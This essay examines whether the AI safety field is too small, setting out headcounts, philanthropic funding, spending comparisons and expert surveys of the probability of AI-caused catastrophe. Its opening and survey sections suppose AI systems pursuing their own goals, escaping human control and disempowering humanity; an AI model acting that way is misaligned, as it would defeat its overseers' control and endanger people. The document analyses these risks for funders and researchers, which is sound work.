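# Is the AI safety field too small for what is at stake?

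## What "too small" means, and how large the field is now

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations whose main work is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), through technical research, policy work or support for either. The gravest of these risks is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field worry that AI systems might pursue their own goals and escape human control, and that people might use such systems to make weapons or take power over others.

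*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people choosing a career, covers a range of approaches. They include methods of training AI systems to have safe goals, evaluations (tests of what a system can do and tends to do), interpretability (the study of how a system reaches its decisions), auditing standards, liability law and agreements between countries. Some of the people who do this work are at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others are at independent non-profits, universities, or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Still others do field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for the field rather than doing its research.

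Many people who take these risks seriously think the field is far too small. Qureshi (2026) makes a typical case in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimating that only a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI. Qureshi argues that this is far fewer than the scale of the coming changes warrants, and far fewer than work on climate change, so each additional person can make a bigger difference. This argument contains three separate claims, and a reader can accept any one without the others.

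### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that the risks warrant more people means that the total is below the optimum, the level of spending at which one more dollar brings exactly one dollar's worth of benefit. The statement about each additional person concerns the marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar or person rather than the average so far. For that claim to guide a choice, the marginal return must be higher here than in some other use of the same dollar or career. The remark about climate change only compares two sizes and gives no information about benefit.

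Suppose a town on a river spends money every year on a flood wall and on its roads, and each additional dollar spent on either prevents less damage than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The table describes three situations the town might be in.

| Wall budget | Road budget | Damage that the next dollar prevents: wall | Damage that the next dollar prevents: roads | Is wall spending below the optimum? | Does the next dollar do more on the wall? | Is the wall budget small beside the road budget? |
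|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50 million | $3.00 | $6.00 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 million | $50 million | $0.50 | $0.20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $60 million | $50 million | $3.00 | $2.00 | Yes | Yes | No |

If the next dollar would prevent $3 of damage when spent on the wall and $6 when spent on the roads, the town should spend more on the wall, but a councillor with one spare dollar should spend it on the roads. If it would prevent only 50 cents of damage on the wall and 20 cents on the roads, the wall is the better use of the dollar, but the town has already overspent on both. The wall may also deserve more money even if it already gets more than the roads.

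Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A government that can raise taxes or move money between departments needs to know whether the field's total resources are below the optimum. A donor with a fixed budget, or a person choosing a career, needs to know where more money or work would do the most good, and may reasonably pass over a field that is below its optimum because another is further below. None of them needs the comparison of sizes for its own sake.

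The comparison is useful only as evidence about the marginal return. Where returns diminish, people tend to do the cheapest and most effective projects first, so a problem that few people have worked on is more likely to have some of them left. This inference fails if effort does not produce progress on the problem, or if nobody can use the additional money. Qureshi infers from the small number of people that each one has a larger effect, and argues separately that progress on the risks is possible, which the inference requires.

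### Limits on the use of money and people

A field can be well below its optimum size and still be unable to use much more money this year. Its absorptive capacity is how much more money it can turn into useful work within a given time. An organisation that receives a large grant must still hire and train staff, so it can absorb much more over three years than over three months. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in these two areas, treats this delay as a reason to give early, because organisations need time to expand and money that reaches them now is therefore worth more than money that reaches them in two years.

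A field is funding-constrained if more money would help it more than more suitable people would, and talent-constrained if the reverse is true. For example, a research group with ten applicants it would gladly hire but salaries for only two is funding-constrained, while a group with salaries for ten but only two applicants who can do the work is talent-constrained. A field can contain both kinds of group at the same time, so describing the whole field as one or the other is at best accurate for most of it.

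The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because money can attract people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for higher salaries, so they can compete for the strongest candidates, and for larger computing budgets, so their current researchers can do more. Higher salaries may draw experienced researchers from other employers within months, but they cannot create more experienced researchers.

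The funder's own account contains evidence of shortages of both people and money. Its head of AI safety grantmaking writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on what the funder can do. The same person expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the most important, which leaves the refused applicants short of money. The account is weaker evidence because it is partly a recruitment notice, with links to open jobs and an appeal for new founders, but a funder that reads proposals from across the field can see its shortages better than most.

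### The field in numbers

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives an early count. At the end of 2016 the largest technical research group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with 7 research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. The whole field had spent that much in 2014, when almost all of the work took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Google DeepMind probably had the second largest group, with the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. These figures are rough. The count assumes a cost of $300,000 a year for each researcher in industry, so the measured spending on a researcher who moved from a non-profit to a company could rise several times over with little change in the work. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spent between $10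 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020.

Counts of people usually use the full-time equivalent, the working time of one full-time employee. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised an earlier estimate from 300 to about 400. The best recent count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time staff at each one worked on AI safety. It estimated 620 people at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations that do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, or about 1,100 in all.

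The same author had put the total at 400 in 2022. If both figures are right, the number of people grew by roughly 40 percent a year, though part of the rise must come from a longer list of organisations. The author's curve for technical staff gives only 21 percent a year. This is probably too low, because the author counted each organisation's present staff in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards, although it had only 3 or 4 at the end of 2016.

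The list overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. Apart Research, a non-profit organisation, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another reader, a technical safety researcher in academia, expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, because many people do safety research at organisations that do not call themselves safety organisations.

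Counts of the field differ because companies spread safety work across teams with other names, many academics do relevant research without calling it AI safety, and government offices combine safety work with other duties. Counting only the staff of self-described AI safety organisations therefore gives a much lower total than trying to count everyone who does the work.

Counts of company safety teams differ widely. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading companies for their own figures and, when they declined, turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column ran in March 2026 as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* and in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai found 119 safety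 staff at Anthropic, and 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. It used a broad definition that included ordinary security work, the protection of users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, three of the companies said the figures were too low, though none of them supplied a better one.

Qureshi also thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount and prefers "a few thousand". 80,000 Hours uses the same estimate but notes that not all of these people focus on AI systems that seek power. Neither shows a calculation for the higher figure, so it is an informed guess, but the gaps in the 2025 list make it plausible.

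Funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone.

Some of the money committed will pay for work in later years. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, covers three. A single grant can also make up a large share of the total: Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend), received $160 million. But the totals leave out money from other philanthropists, the companies' spending on their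 own safety teams, and government budgets.

| Year | People (full-time equivalents) | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | $1.75 million, spending | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* |
| 2015 | | $3.28 million, spending | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* |
| 2016 | | $6.56 million, spending | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* |
| 2020 | | $10 to 50 million, spending | Ord |
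| January 2023 | about 400 | | Hilton |
| 2024 | | $168 million, commitments of one funder | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about 1,100 | $351 million, commitments of one funder | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*; Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | "a few thousand" (a guess, with a wider scope) | over $1 billion expected, commitments of one funder | Qureshi; Coefficient Giving |

The entries do not form a continuous series, because definitions differ between sources, but they are enough to show that two phrases still in use are out of date. "A few hundred people" was accurate in 2022 and early 2023. "Tens of millions of dollars" matches Ord's estimate for 2020, but in August 2026 alone one funder committed about seven times the upper end of his range. An argument that depends on either phrase needs new figures. If returns diminish, an extra dollar adds less now that the field receives hundreds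 of millions a year than it did in 2020, though how much less has to be calculated.

### The order of the questions

To judge whether the field is too small, a person can start by comparing spending on AI safety with other spending. This comparison requires the fewest assumptions but is also the least conclusive. The next step is to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because the amount worth spending depends directly on it. Someone who concludes that the probability is negligible can stop there. Anyone else can combine it with an estimate of how much spending lowers the risk, and calculate whether current spending is below the optimum.

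A high estimate of the marginal return assumes that the field can put the next dollar to use. That depends on whether the supply of experienced researchers is the real limit, whether organisations and funders can spend more money well in the time available, and whether fast growth lowers the quality of the work. These questions have become more pressing because the largest funder's commitments doubled in one year and may nearly triple in the next, while the number of people in the field took three years to rise from about 400 to about 1,100.

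These steps make objections to the whole enterprise easier to weigh, because each objection disputes a particular step. Critics who consider the risk too speculative to justify the spending reject the probability, or the use of such probabilities at all. Those who believe the field does harm, or draws attention away from other concerns, dispute the value of the next dollar and may think it is negative. The decision comes last and differs for each person who faces it. A funder compares a grant with its funding bar, the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which it still gives money. A person choosing a career has to ask what they in particular would add, and what they would otherwise do.

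## Comparing AI safety spending with other spending

The most common argument that the AI safety field is too small compares its budget with a much larger one. The best-known example is Toby Ord's observation in *The Precipice* that humanity spends less each year on preventing existential catastrophes than on ice cream. Others compare spending on AI safety with spending on climate change, or with what companies spend to make AI systems more capable. Funders need to know what, if anything, these comparisons imply.

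### Ice cream and climate change

Ord compared a market estimate of about $60 billion for ice cream in 2018 with spending on all existential risks, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The ice cream figure was 1,200 to 6,000 times as large as his 2020 estimate for AI alone. It is still up to 60 times as large as the $1 billion or more that one funder expects to commit in 2026. The world spent more on ice cream than on AI safety in 2020 and still does after AI safety spending has grown at least twentyfold, so the comparison can't show whether that growth was enough.

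The comparison with ice cream also doesn't show how much the world should spend. Anisa Lacey's report on a seminar Ord gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, says he suggested starting with 1 percent of global GDP. That would be more than $1 trillion a year for all existential risks, over sixteen times the ice cream market, so he must have had other grounds for it. But since the world already spends so much on a treat, the comparison does show that it could afford to spend far more on these risks.

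Climate change is a closer match, because it is also a global risk that donors pay to reduce. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors, put philanthropy for reducing climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which it estimated was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. The appeal does not state the AI figure, but dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient Giving's own $168 million in 2024 was between 22 and 37 percent of that total. Either other donors gave more than most people assume, or the estimate includes work, such as AI policy, that the $168 million leaves out.

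The ratio of climate philanthropy to AI safety funding has fallen sharply since 2024. If climate philanthropy has stayed at its 2023 level, it was 54 to 89 times Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2024 and 26 to 43 times in 2025, and will be 9 to 15 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. That is a drop by a factor of about six in two years, though some of the 2026 grants pay for work in later years. Including other AI safety funders would lower the ratio in each year.

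Figures for AI safety spending go out of date quickly. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that this funder had granted the field a total of $330 million by 2023. In August 2026 alone, it committed more than that. Climate philanthropy was 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, but that ratio is now out of date.

### Comparisons within AI

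A third group of comparisons is between spending on safety and spending on the rest of AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. It describes this share as comparable to funding for capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of the methods behind current AI systems.

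The authors support their call for a third with an argument, not a calculation. They argue that the stakes are high and that many of the technical problems have received comparatively little work, so more research may bring progress, although they do not know whether it can solve the problems in time. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. This is a reasonable case for much more than 3 percent, but it gives no reason to prefer a third to a fifth or a half.

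The proposed third of research budgets would also cover more kinds of work than the AI safety field does. The paper's list of research problems includes bias in AI systems, unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and defences against cyberattacks that use AI. A company could spend a third of its research budget on this list and still spend little on preventing an existential catastrophe. The call is addressed to companies and governments, so more philanthropy would not satisfy it.

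Counts of research papers have the same difficulty. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in April 2024 on a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which used a database of 260 million scholarly articles. The researchers classed 2 percent of all AI research as safety research. The share was 5 percent among American papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent among Chinese ones. The researchers' definition of safety went beyond existential risks, so the share on catastrophic risks must have been smaller. But companies do not publish all their safety work, and OpenAI did not appear in the count as a major contributor to AI research.

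How small AI safety spending looks depends mainly on which larger total it is compared with. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic, on optimistic assumptions, projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025. This implies spending of about $9.7 billion, or 28 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025, about 800 times Coefficient Giving's commitment.

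| Measure | AI safety | Larger total | Ratio | Source of the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for research budgets | at least one third | the whole budget | 3 or less | Bengio and colleagues |
| One funder against one company, 2025 | $351 million | $9.7 billion | 28 | Epoch AI |
| Staff at four AI companies, 2026 | 373 | more than 11,000 | at least 29 | Olson |
| AI research papers | 2 percent | all papers | 50 | Semafor |
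| One funder against US private investment, 2025 | $351 million | $285.9 billion | about 800 | Stanford HAI |

Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website that collects figures on AI, puts spending on capability at 200 to 1,200 dollars for every dollar spent on safety, though it says the ratio depends on how one counts.

### What each side includes

Both of the money comparisons in the table count some safety work in the figure that safety spending is compared with. Anthropic's $9.7 billion includes the cost of its safety researchers, which the $351 million leaves out. It also includes the cost of serving customers, which does not make its models more capable. Private investment is money that companies receive from investors and may spend in later years or on products that only use AI.

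Staff numbers avoid some of these problems but don't measure spending. Olson describes investment in safety roles as close to a rounding error compared with spending on capabilities, but her evidence is a headcount. Computing power is a large share of an AI company's costs, and a small safety team could use a lot of it or almost none.

Shares of computing power are no easier to establish. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan starts from a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These numbers are assumed for a scenario, not measured. The best-known public promise is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to the alignment of superintelligent AI. Gan notes that the pledge covered the computing power the company had secured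 by then, to be used over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount is 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

A fixed share would also be hard to enforce. Outside observers can detect large amounts of computing, but they have more trouble telling safety research from capability research, and genuine safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable. A rule requiring one third for safety would therefore give companies a reason to relabel existing work as safety research.

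The climate comparison includes only philanthropy. Governments and businesses spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cutting emissions, and including that money would raise the ratio from 20 to several hundred or more. A fair total for AI safety would then have to include spending by government institutes and company teams. The wider totals are better for judging what another dollar would achieve, because a donor can't fund a project that a government has already paid for. Comparing philanthropy alone makes sense only if donors pay for things that governments and companies will not, such as criticism of those governments and companies.

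### What a ratio shows about the next dollar

A spending ratio, even one based on perfect data, does not show what the money achieves. The world spends far more on treating malaria than smallpox, but this is no reason to move money to smallpox, which no longer infects anyone. Differences in cost can also justify large differences in budget. Reducing emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and factories, while most AI safety spending goes to salaries and computing. The best budget for climate change could therefore be many times the best budget for AI safety, even if the two risks were equally grave.

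The results are also harder to compare than the budgets. Campos and Schiff point out that the environmental movement can measure wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions, while funders of work on extreme risks from AI have no clear measure of success. A donor can at least estimate the emissions that a climate grant prevents, but has to judge an AI safety grant by indirect signs and a theory of how a catastrophe would happen.

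Gan's model suggests that two companies that both start with a 5 percent share for safety could get very different results from the same additional computing power for safety. In the main scenario, safety research gets computing power that would otherwise serve customers, who lose about two months' worth of services in total, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. These results follow from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces knowledge and how far that knowledge reduces the danger, and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan also finds that additional computing power for safety achieves relatively little if much of the progress in safety would happen without dedicated computing power.

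Budget comparisons can also be used to argue for spending less on AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $65 million to biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks, which was less than a fifth of what it committed to AI safety. If extra money should always go to the field with the smaller budget, Coefficient Giving should have moved money from AI safety to biosecurity. To defend its choice, it has to argue that AI is the larger risk or that its AI grants achieve more, and the ratio of the two budgets can't establish either claim.

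Capability spending is a more relevant comparison than the others in one respect, because capability research may cause the risk. If safety work has to keep pace with capabilities, the share of resources that goes to safety matters in itself, and a safety budget that doubles while capability spending triples has fallen behind. Gan takes this view, assuming that learning about safety depends on the share of computing power and not on the amount. But a method that makes one AI system safe might also work on a larger system at little extra cost. In that case, growth in capability spending would not by itself require a larger safety budget. The case for a fixed share, such as one third, depends heavily on which view is closer to the truth.

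### When a large ratio is evidence

Defenders of the comparisons reply that a large ratio still makes it likely that good, cheap opportunities remain. Coefficient Giving, for example, cites the climate figure as evidence that AI safety is underfunded for the size of the risk, and concludes that more money for known opportunities would still have a large effect. This conclusion needs an explanation of why others haven't funded those opportunities. If donors rejected the projects because they examined them and found them poor, a small budget is evidence of low returns.

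Ord explains the low spending without assuming that the available projects are poor. A country that reduces an existential risk pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including people not yet born, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. Elected politicians look only a few years ahead, and people tend to underestimate dangers they have never experienced. Spending on ice cream doesn't face these problems because the buyer gets the benefit. The explanation fits research on distant catastrophes and international agreements well, but it fits less well where companies have commercial reasons to do the work, such as making AI systems follow their users' instructions.

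Coefficient Giving also offers more direct evidence. It says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Its reasons have more to do with who the donor is than with a shortage of money. Good Ventures may not be a suitable donor for some conservative policy groups, and European policy groups benefit from having European donors. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more. These are good reasons for a new donor to consider the field, though they come from an organisation that was looking for such donors. But the estimate compares AI safety grants with one another, so it cannot show that AI safety is a better use of money than climate work.

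To compare the value of another dollar in each field, a donor needs to know the ratio of the two budgets and the relative value of doubling each one. Suppose returns in both fields are logarithmic, so every doubling of a field's budget adds the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's current budget. If the climate budget is 20 times as large as the AI safety budget, and doubling either would be equally valuable, the next dollar does 20 times as much good in AI safety. If doubling the climate budget would be 20 times as valuable, the next dollar does the same amount of good in either field. With the 2026 ratio, AI safety loses its advantage once doubling the climate budget is 9 to 15 times as valuable. The value of doubling the AI safety budget depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the additional work would remove.

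## Choosing which probabilities of catastrophe to use

Every figure for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, often called p(doom), is somebody's judgement about an event that has never happened. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of current AI methods, who considers it effectively zero. If a safety programme removes a fixed share of the risk, it is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 10 percent as when it is 0.1 percent. A funder therefore needs to know who gave a figure and what question they were answering.

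### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. 2,778 people took part, 15 percent of those contacted. In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, and the question had no time limit. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

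Other respondents, chosen at random, saw different wordings. One group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and its median estimate was 10 percent. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions, but the gap between the two means is probably too large to be due to chance. Describing a cause seems to make the outcome look more probable.

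The researchers also asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide a total probability of 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent.

AI Impacts put the same general question to researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives 19,874 invitations and a 10 percent response rate. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer doubled to 10 percent, but the mean rose only to 18.3 percent.

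Opinion probably moved less than the doubled median suggests. People favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5 percent to 10. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. In the later survey, 51 percent did so across the three wordings combined.

Low response rates could bias the results if people who worry about AI are more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias from characteristics such as career stage less of a concern, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't. The later survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues where the survey found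 its names.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the likelihood of a range of dangers. As Hadshar describes, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

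The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', which Kauk (2026) rounds to an order of magnitude in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

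The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. A future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI systems would therefore not count as extinction, but it would count as "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys. This explains some of the difference between the two sources, and it makes the tournament's figures too low to use as probabilities of all existential catastrophes.

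The organisers had hoped that discussion and prizes would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge in most risk categories. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their later record does not settle which group's probabilities to use. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, it might not have been better at predicting events decades away.

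| Survey or tournament | Outcome | Time span | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | 1,321 researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | 661 researchers | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, from AI advances | 100 years | 655 researchers | 5% | 14.4% |
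| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" result, if machines outperform people at every task | Long run | 2,704 researchers | 5% | 9% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | Part of a sample of 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | AI experts | 3% | |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | |

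Two other estimates fall within the same range. Using data from March 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century, and about a 10 percent chance of one from AI.

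### Figures from people at AI companies

Some heads of AI companies have given higher numbers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Neither gave a date, and Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that humanity would survive.

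Their employees are sometimes more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

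The time span makes a large difference. If the risk were the same every year, a 5 percent chance by 2100 would mean about 0.07 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance within a decade about 1 percent a year, or 15 times as much. Hubinger's figure is therefore much further from the survey medians than it looks.

People at these companies know the technology well, but those who speak publicly are not a random sample. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers found participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the participants, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays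 her.

### How the sample, the question and the average change the result

A survey at a Harvard University event shows how much the average estimate can depend on who is asked. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, but people who attend an event on existential risk are probably already more worried than most.

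A similar problem affects the choice of experts. Field found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher probabilities. Perhaps people who examine the arguments find them convincing, or perhaps people who already fear AI read more about it. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, so a funder should not automatically prefer the figures of those who have studied the risk most.

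Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the questions, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses that threat. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But her own paper cites a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less susceptible to this effect.

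Some widely quoted figures concern disasters far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 percent. Most estimates of existential risk do not specify how much safety work to assume, although that assumption could matter as much as it did here.

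A funder who asks an AI system for the probability of catastrophe will probably get an answer of around 10 percent. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was exactly 10 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls, in which case their answers add no evidence beyond those polls.

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of survey. Suppose five experts answer 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, the mean is 17.2 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 4.4 percent. This third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five results, takes the fifth root and converts the answer back into a probability. If the first expert says 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the median stays the same and the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 1.8 percent. A single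 answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the simple mean is misleading when people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The essay's best estimate of the risk from uncontrolled AI is 1.6 percent, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. In the essay's online discussion, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

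That argument is a good one for setting a budget. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 60 percent, in which case safety work would be very valuable. The mean takes this into account, while the median ignores how high the highest answers are. But the mean also gives careless or extreme answers a lot of influence. Kauk's analysis of the 2023 survey implies that the top 5 percent of respondents answered 70 percent or more, so they alone contributed at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2 percent.

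### Whether the figures can support a budget

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. No class of past events is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to predict it the way an insurer predicts accidents, by counting past accidents among similar drivers. There is also no settled theory that predicts what advanced AI will do to humanity, as the laws of motion let astronomers calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. That leaves the judgement of forecasters, which nobody can score because each year without a catastrophe is compatible with both a 1 percent and a 10 percent forecast.

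The objection is largely right about the quality of the evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of Metaculus replies that numerical forecasts at least show who predicts AI progress well. That helps with questions that resolve soon, but it did not help to choose between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose records are about equal.

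Unreliable estimates do not justify confidence that the risk is low, either. The risk analyst Aryeh Englander observed in a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their suggestion that restrictions on AI would increase it.

A funder also has to decide whether to pay for safety work, and the decision implies something about the probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a government can buy a programme for $1 billion, values the avoidance of a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, and expects the programme to remove one thousandth of the risk. The programme is worth buying if

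probability × share of the risk removed × value of avoiding the catastrophe > cost.

With these invented numbers, the threshold is a probability of 0.1 percent. A government that refuses must either think the probability is lower or doubt that the programme would remove one thousandth of the risk. A refusal therefore puts a limit only on the government's estimate of the probability multiplied by the share of the risk removed, since someone who expects the work to achieve nothing can refuse at any level of risk.

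Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates of the risk and would do good even if it were negligible. This is a sensible standard for defences against cyberattacks, which are useful anyway. But it would exclude a grant whose only purpose is to prevent an existential catastrophe, just as setting the probability of catastrophe at zero would.

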